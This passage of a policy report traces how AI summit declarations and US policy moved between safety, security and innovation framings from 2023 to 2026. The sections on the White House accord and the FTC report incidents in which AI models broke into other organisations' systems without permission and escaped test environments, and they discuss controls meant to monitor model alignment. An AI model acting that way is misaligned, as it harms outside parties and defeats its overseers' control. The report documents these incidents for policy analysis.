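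The emphasis on access also suited American efforts to sell AI abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as a step towards "real AI sovereignty", by which Kratsios meant that countries should build on American technology instead of waiting until they could make everything themselves. That is close to the dependence Mensch warned about, but a French minister and an American one could both endorse a sentence in favour of access without agreeing on whose data centres would provide it. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit.

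Britain's position is harder to explain. It had judged the Paris declaration on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration is worse by both standards. It leaves out governance, and its security section is about AI systems rather than weapons or attacks on the state.

British ministers went to New Delhi to promote growth, jobs and better public services, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), and the declaration supports all three. Signing also required little of Britain, and refusing would have set it apart from the United States and every other member of the G7. Britain's decision to sign makes it somewhat more likely, though far from proven, that the American position influenced its refusal to sign in Paris, because Britain's stated objections applied at both summits but the United States refused only there.

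### Counting the words

CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, observed that the Bletchley text repeats "risk" and "safety" while the New Delhi declaration uses neither word. This is correct, even counting the headings. The New Delhi declaration also does not use "safe" or "harm".

CEPA quoted the declaration less carefully on security. The governments wrote that "deepening our understanding" of potential security aspects remains important, but CEPA quoted them as writing that "potential security aspects remain important", which is a stronger claim.

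Counts of six words across the four declarations show how large the change was. The counts use the Bletchley Declaration as published by the UK government, the Seoul leaders' text in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the embassy's copy of the New Delhi declaration.

The counts cover the running text and leave out titles, section headings and lists of signatories. They include plurals and hyphenated forms such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", but not related words such as "safe", "cybersecurity", "innovative" and "accessibility". The main rows include words that appear in names, such as "safety" in "AI Safety Summit" or "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and a separate row gives the count for "safety" without those names. Figures in brackets are rates per 1,000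 words.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | about 795 | 891 |
| "risk" | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "safety", without names | 11 (9.7) | 5 (7.3) | 3 (3.8) | 0 |
| "security" | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 2 (2.2) |
| "frontier" | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |
| "innovation" | 2 (1.8) | 3 (4.4) | 3 (3.8) | 3 (3.4) |
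| "access" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 (6.7) |

The word "risk" became less frequent at each successive summit, and most of the decline came between Bletchley and Seoul, while Joe Biden was still president and Rishi Sunak still prime minister. "Safety" also became less frequent each time, excluding names that contain the word. When those names are counted, the Seoul leaders used it slightly more often than the Bletchley governments did.

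The row for "innovation" shows that the word became more frequent in Seoul, when "safety" was still common, and that its rate has slipped a little since. This does not fit the common story that growth replaced safety. The new word in New Delhi is "access", which suits a host that wanted AI to spread. Many developing countries use this version of the innovation framing, in which the aim is to avoid being left behind.

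### The limits of a word count

The texts are short, so one extra use of a word raises its rate by about one per 1,000 words. The difference between 4.4 and 3.4 for "innovation" is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between eighteen uses of "risk" and none clearly is.

Word counts also ignore meaning. The word "security" appears in the Bletchley Declaration only in the phrase "food security", although the governments there were openly worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. Counting the word would therefore make the security framing look weakest at the summits where governments discussed weapons most.

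The host government normally writes the draft, so the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations differ partly because the British government wanted to lead on safety and the Indian government wanted wider access. Other governments can object, and the easiest way to get nearly 90 of them to sign is to delete whatever any of them dislikes. The remaining text shows what the most reluctant signatory would tolerate, so it is poor evidence of what a typical signatory believes.

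The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to EU delegations on 10 February, contains a revised draft that already has the final wording of the security section and does not use "risk" or "safety". Negotiators had therefore agreed to omit the words at least nine days before the date on the declaration, so Kratsios's speech cannot have caused the omission. Vaishnaw used both words in public, which suggests that India had no great objection to them. But only the first draft could show whether India left them out or another government had them removed.

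Companion texts also matter, though the count leaves them out. The Seoul leaders' declaration uses "frontier" only twice, once in a name. The next day's ministerial statement, available on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls it "imperative" to guard against the full range of AI risks, including those of frontier models. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration does not mention it.

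### What the companies promised in New Delhi

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February, would have been the obvious side agreement to carry the summit's safety content. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies involved, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

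The companies made two voluntary promises. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to improve testing in languages and cultures that current evaluations neglect, with each company free to choose its methods.

Nolan's article calls these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates their connection to safety. As described, the second is meant to make the models work well for more people. It could also help with safety if testers checked, for example, whether a model that refuses to explain a nerve agent in English also refuses in Tamil. Neither promise includes a risk threshold or any circumstance in which a company would hold back a model, which were the core of what companies had agreed to in Seoul.

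The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was more critical. He said that participants in the corridors had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. His account suggests that the declaration is not a reliable record of what people at the summit were worried about, although he works for an organisation that campaigns on those risks.

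### The G7 and other bodies

The change also appeared in G7 documents. In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that covers, among other things, tests for biological threats and self-replicating models. In 2025 the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that their main worries were the strain on power grids and the "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". An annex sets out how to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. The statement does not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological weapons.

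The comparison is slightly unfair, because a code for developers will naturally dwell on hazards more than a statement on prosperity will. The G7's 2024 documents are a better baseline. That year its ministers wrote an action plan on adopting AI at work, which is much closer in subject to the 2025 statement, and they repeatedly noted risks. Even a G7 paper on AI and tourism had several pages on what could go wrong. So the difference in subject does not explain all of the change.

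Kraus also traces the G7's statements back before ChatGPT, and describes a return to the group's early outlook. From 2016 to 2018 the group was mostly enthusiastic about AI, with some attention to bias, privacy and misuse. Over this longer period, the alarm of 2023 looks more like the exception, though the 2025 leaders said less about risk than the 2018 leaders did.

NATO's 2024 AI strategy had a section on misuse. In 2025, NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" to do so. Japan, which had led the Hiroshima process, passed a law in 2025 to promote the development and use of AI.

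### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva. According to Swissinfo (2026), President Guy Parmelin announced this in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The office calls the event a summit on AI governance, so "safe" and "governance", both missing from the New Delhi declaration, are back in the host's plans. "Safe use" is still narrower than Bletchley's concern, because it emphasizes how people use AI over what a model might do by itself. But the Swiss have deliberately left room in the agenda for new developments.

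Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will coordinate the preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit, which include a series of public consultations and smaller events called "Road to Geneva". The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government will not let them influence the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

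Some Swiss politicians want much more from the meeting. In his column *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear power, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. He proposes that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute do for AI what the government laboratory in Spiez does for chemical and biological agents. Members of every group in the Swiss parliament have put forward a motion for this level of ambition and the money to match. The government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

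## Advanced models as a security concern in the United States, 2026

In February 2026, Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. At the time, his government had no plan to vet American models either. Anthropic then announced a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into software, and by the first week of May, White House officials were discussing whether to test new models before their developers released them.

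Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not make it generally available. According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic limited initial access to certain companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, which would use the model for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. No federal law required Anthropic to tell the government what Mythos could do, because the reporting duty in the 2023 order had lapsed fifteen months earlier, but CAISI had a voluntary testing agreement with the company.

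In February, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from an American legal institute. Officials had first treated Anthropic as a security problem for withholding its technology from the military. After April, they worried about what other people might do with that technology and also wanted to use it themselves. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the White House was looking for ways around its own ban on Anthropic so that agencies could use Mythos.

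### Testing agreements and the comparison with drug approval

Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about models like Mythos. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios' two sources said this plan predated Mythos, so the model probably sped up a change already under way in parts of the government.

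On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). A year earlier, its renaming had looked to some observers like the end of its safety work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change from the policy of rapid innovation without guardrails, though the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 2024.

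CAISI was small for the job, and its leadership was unsettled. Its new director, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic, and the administration dismissed him within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him at the end of April. According to Goldman, Congress had approved $55 million in January for AI research and measurement at NIST and up to $10 million to expand CAISI. The British institute has £66 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered CAISI underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts.

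On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the White House was studying a much bigger plan, an order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe". He compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration handles drugs.

A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, and may not sell it until the agency agrees. Applied to AI, this would put the burden of proof on the developer and give the government a veto, much like the "gates" that some participants had proposed at Bletchley Park and that no government there adopted. The 2023 order, which Trump had revoked as too burdensome, contained nothing so strict. Hassett also said that the system should let American AI lead the world, so he evidently saw no conflict between a licence and the innovation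 framing, although other people in and around the White House did.

### The order Trump did not sign in May

The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and invited the heads of AI companies to the Oval Office. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it cancelled the event after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of it (Engadget, *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*) and said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

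On 2 June, the president signed an order that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described as nearly identical to the draft. The main change was that the government would have access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90.

Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so Hassett's drug-approval model had disappeared from the text before Trump shelved the May version. Some accounts of the lobbying are hard to reconcile with this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cited a source who credited Sacks with securing both a voluntary framework and the shorter period, but Lennett's comparison shows that the May framework was already voluntary. The same source said that some officials wanted a mandatory framework, so Sacks may have been defending the voluntary one against them. The industry's demonstrable gain between May and June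 was a 60-day cut in the period.

Those 60 days could still matter to a company that releases a new model every few months. A three-month review would take up most of the time before its next release, while a one-month review could overlap with the company's own final tests. The shorter period also gives testers less time to find out what a model can do, even though difficult evaluations take just as long.

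### How section 3 of the June order works

The June 2026 order, officially Executive Order 14409, is mostly about protecting computers. Its second section tells agencies to strengthen government networks and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The part about frontier models is section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following system:

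1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also decide how well a model has to do for the government to call it a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model meets that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
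3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

This section of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can skip every step that involves them, and the order gives no one the power to delay a release.

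The 30 days in the executive order come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", who get it before the public does. The word "other" suggests that the drafters regarded the government as the first trusted partner. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), for example, refers to "pre-publication access".

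Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to sell it to everyone from 1 December. Under the text, the NSA could have the model from 1 September, three months before the public. Under the common description, it would get the model on 1 November, a month after the banks. The difference matters because a model is easier to steal once a dozen outside companies have it. If the company had no partner stage and sold the model to everyone on 1 October, the text would not strictly fit, though the government would presumably expect to see the model in September. The drafters seem to have had in mind a release like that of Mythos, with defenders first and customers later.

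Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The designation therefore marks a model as both a possible danger and a tool that defenders should have.

Developers' reasons for volunteering are less clear. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards, so a company that stays out may face informal pressure once its competitors have joined. Companies may also want a say in who counts as a trusted partner. The firm saw two problems with putting the NSA in charge. The criteria are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet them, and the public cannot comment on them. A foreign developer might also hesitate to give its best model to an American spy agency.

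The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that coverage would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part or a month was too short to find the risks. It added that the order provides no funding and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse. CISA was poorly placed to help. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and wanted to reduce its budget by another $700 million.

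### The 2023 and June 2026 orders compared

| | The 2023 order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | The NSA director's decision, based on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Compulsion | A legal duty to report, with no power to stop a release | None, and an express bar on compulsory licensing |
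| Evaluator | The developer, which reported its results to Commerce | Government agencies, with the NSA director deciding on designation |
| Publicity | A public threshold, and reports to the government that nobody had to publish | A secret threshold and secret tests, with results shared with developers "as appropriate" |

Trump's officials chose a benchmark as the trigger, which suited the danger they cared about better than the 2023 reporting rule's compute threshold. A model trained with too little compute to fall under the 2023 rule could still qualify under the June order if it was good enough at hacking. But nobody can run a benchmark on a model before it exists, so the June order, unlike its predecessor, gives the government no notice of what companies are planning.

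The June order covers a much narrower range of risks. It excludes a model trained on viral genomes, even one that could help design a pathogen, because such a model cannot hack computer systems. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the NSA does not consider those risks when deciding which models to designate.

The larger omission is the model's own behavior. Section 3 covers what a model can do, and section 4 covers criminals who use AI, including people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". Both treat AI as a tool that people use. A cyber benchmark would show that a model can break into a company's servers, but not whether it might do so without being told to. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum to bring frontier models into national security work. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it requires the systems that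 agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable", which resembles the passage on control in the 2025 Action Plan. The government wanted controllable models for its own staff but did not ask developers to show that the models they sold to others were controllable.

The row on evaluators shows a real increase in government involvement. Biden's order only required companies to submit their own test results. Axios first reported that it would have had the government run independent tests, then corrected the story. Under Biden, the government tested models through the AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements. Trump's order made such testing presidential policy and put the security agencies in charge of it, while NIST, CAISI's parent body, is only consulted.

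### Secret evaluations and the ban on foreign users

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

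A detailed report on which model is best at attacking a power grid, and by what method, would help an attacker. That is a reason to remove dangerous details from reports, but it does not obviously require CAISI to publish nothing. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the national cyber director and the White House science adviser to let the centre resume publication (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings benefit other researchers. He also reminded the two officials that CAISI had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones, so the pause stopped publication by a body that had been publicising the American lead.

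On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5, the version open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5. This was the most forceful federal action of the year, and it was unrelated to the order's framework. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

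The bureau relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. The NSA's benchmark did not exist yet, and the order had given Commerce only a consulting role in designing it. Some suspected that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had influenced the decision, but allies of the administration denied it. The restriction did not last long. Commerce must at least have loosened it by late July, because the British AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 by then.

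The episode makes the framework less voluntary in practice, because a company that releases its model without showing it to the NSA could suddenly lose its foreign customers. The Brennan Center similarly argued that developers know they could face legal and financial trouble if they go ahead without the government's approval. This risk strengthens the case for joining. The episode also shows a weakness of the framework, since even a company that had cooperated fully would have had no assurance that another agency would leave its model alone.

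### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued.

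Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Trump's order uses the term for everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, confirmed that existing legal definitions had not changed for the time being. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition. The draft was therefore due on 28 November, but only Congress could enact it.

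Trump's reasons for the new term belong to the innovation framing. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the White House said the term better captured the technology's promise, and that the president called people who still used the old one "the enemy". He also expressed some caution on 4 December, saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful.

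The name change had little effect on policy, and agencies applied it inconsistently. Giella found that the State Department called its chip supply chain programme a Super Intelligence effort but used "AI" four times further down the page. Six of the twelve Energy Department projects in an announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use the new term only for a model at or near actual superintelligence.

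As Lieu's objection suggests, a term that covers every kind of AI makes it harder for officials to discuss the systems that worry people most. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he meant systems more capable than people. To describe that proposal accurately, a federal official who followed the order would have to explain that it did not apply to spam filters.

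### The White House accord

The voluntary agreement that Trump and six companies signed the same day has more substance. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both of which made commitments at the Seoul summit, are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

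- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The design resembles financial regulation, in which a bank's managers, its own auditors, an outside firm and the board check one another's work. It is stronger on outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments, which only asked companies to explain how outsiders were involved. But none of its four layers contains anything like the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if those controls are poorly designed.

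The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and also requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That last requirement reflects the agent view of AI, which was missing from the June order, and events over the summer probably explain the change. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Meta disclosed a testing incident, and Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Three of the six signatories had now seen the problem in their own laboratories. The Trump administration had dropped Biden's clause about evading human control, but the president had now signed a document that asked companies to monitor whether their models were aligned.

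The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that putting its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

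The September text had no deadlines. The White House task force on AI, which adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, so an intelligence official again leads the work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

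| Promise | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Bring basic company standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance with the accord | End of January 2027 |

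Companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for completing the audits. The auditors may also have little to audit at first, because each company can hire one a month before its minimum standards are due. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a statement that the controls monitor alignment in critical areas so that models do not enter digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". The first timetable therefore kept the language from September about models acting on their own.

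### Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission

On the day of that meeting, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that develop or use AI. The guidance came from the department's own Super Intelligence task force, which appears to be separate from Clayton's. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memorandum creates no new legal obligations and that the department does not intend to become a "general regulator" of AI.

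The memorandum is a clear American example of the product framing because it places AI under the same long-standing obligations as any other industry's products. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors will ask whether people took part in the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. A company whose model breaks into a stranger's computer during a test is therefore probably safe from prosecution if it did not intend this and had serious controls. That should reassure companies that read section 4 of the June order as a threat. Ropes & Gray had advised clients in June to check whether computer fraud law might apply to an agent that exceeded its authority.

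The guidance also gives the accord some indirect legal weight. It cites the accord's call for strong internal controls, and prosecutors may give a company credit for a programme that devotes proper attention to AI risk, even if the programme fails to prevent misconduct. Under the guidance, companies should be able to explain what their AI is authorised to do and how managers learn about incidents, and instructing a system to "follow the law" is not enough to establish that a programme is effective. A company that never signed the accord now has a reason to adopt something similar, which is how Ropes & Gray had expected voluntary standards to spread.

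In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The inquiry began during the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

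The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers AI companies as it does other businesses. If a company assures customers that it tests its models in a secure environment, and the models repeatedly escape, the assurance may be deceptive. The commission does not need to explain why the models escaped. It can act immediately, without a new statute or a definition of frontier AI, but the law fits some incidents badly. If an escaped model attacks a business's servers, that business may never have bought anything from the developer or read its assurances.

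A subpoena is compulsory, unlike the June framework and the accord, so the federal government has recovered some of the power to demand safety information that it gave up when it revoked the 2023 order. Biden's rule would have required every developer above the threshold to report test results before anything went wrong, whereas the FTC demands information from particular companies, usually after something has gone wrong. Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. If so, a consumer regulator could influence frontier models more than the June framework, which was written for them.

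### Reversal or continuation

Several observers saw a complete change of course. In an interview with Goldman, Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, called the May plans "a 180" for an administration that had opposed any regulation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) noted that the administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety efforts. Officials' statements support this reading. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick complained that people used national security as a cover for regulation. A year later, Trump cited national security when he asked the NSA to decide which commercial models needed special attention.

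The administration presents the same events as one consistent policy. The White House's fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), groups it with the end of Biden's "overreaching" rules, the Action Plan and the order against state laws. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also thought that the order broadly continued an approach based on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers. It saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. The Action Plan had already recommended in July 2025 that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks.

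The June order is better described as a continuation, because it revived none of the legal duties that Trump had cancelled and a developer could ignore section 3 without breaking any law. Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, by contrast, called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content.

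Thierer's worry looked more justified after 12 June. The export directive broke with the policy of 2025 much more sharply than anything in the order did, because the government cut off users of a model already on sale without a public test or hearing. The FTC's subpoenas were compulsory too. The directive and the subpoenas both used powers Congress had granted long before Mythos, so neither needed the licensing system Trump had ruled out. The accord also broke with earlier policy by changing what officials were willing to call a danger. In 2025 CAISI's listed priorities were attacks by people using AI, but by the end of 2026 the White House was setting dates for companies to show that they could keep their own models from breaking into other people's systems.

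## Why the framing changed, and what the changes mean

The Trump administration cancelled the reporting duty for frontier developers in January 2025. In December 2026 it gave the largest of them deadlines to show that they could keep their models under control. Trump's return to power cannot explain both moves, because he was president for both. The other popular explanations also fit only some of the changes since 2023, because each relies on a cause that arose after other changes had already happened.

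### Trump's return and its effect abroad

The change of president is enough to explain the revocation of the 2023 order. The Washington Times (2024) quotes Trump telling a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. Fortune (2024) reported that Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. An advocate told Fortune that, within the week, agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

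Trump's influence on other governments is harder to establish. Kraus argues that foreign leaders who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington had reason to avoid AI policies that Trump disliked. Britain is the most obvious possible example. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, warned in March 2025 that ministers might be delaying their AI bill to align with the United States. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* connects both the delay and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement to reports that the government hoped to escape American tariffs.

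The timing fits and the motive is plausible, but this explanation is an inference by outsiders. Britain also still had no bill at the end of 2026, even though Washington had itself become more interested in oversight by then. Disagreement among ministers over the bill's scope is probably part of the reason for the delay.

Trump's return also cannot explain the earliest changes. The word "risk" was already much rarer in the Seoul leaders' declaration of May 2024, when Biden was still president, and France had changed its position before that.

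### France, Mistral and the lobbyists

In mid-2022 France proposed that the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, should cover general-purpose models. On 1 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about models that don't behave as their makers intend. Less than three weeks later the three governments opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in a joint paper, described in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They wrote that the risks lay in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself", and they wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first.

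By then, a year before Trump's election, ChatGPT had come out and France had an AI company to protect, neither of which was true in mid-2022. The company, Mistral, started in April 2023 and had raised €105 million by June. Cédric O had called for more regulation in 2022, when he was France's digital minister. In 2023, while working with Mistral, he warned that the AI Act "could kill" the company.

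Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, collected evidence of AI companies' unusual access to governments. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and watched Macron make an announcement based on it the next. The German developer Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, it argued for regulating applications but not models, which became the joint paper's position.

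Polu's remark is better evidence than the number of meetings because he describes an idea becoming policy, though a founder has some reason to exaggerate his influence. It is still hard to say how much the companies changed anyone's mind, since governments that already want a national champion will meet with one anyway. Macron had backed start-ups since 2017, and the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, defended the joint paper by saying that Germany wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

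The three governments did not get everything they asked for. The final Act includes transparency duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with the most computing power. Mistral's head called it "perfectly manageable". Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes campaigners' later reports of similar pressure, mainly from American companies, over the code of practice that spells out those duties.

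In the United States, lobbying explains the details of policy better than its direction. Lobbying preceded the cancelled signing ceremony of May 2026 and the cut in government access from 90 days to 30, but Trump still signed an order. Company leaders had softened their public message well before then. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement on extinction in 2023, but by May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

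### Rivalry with China, before and after DeepSeek

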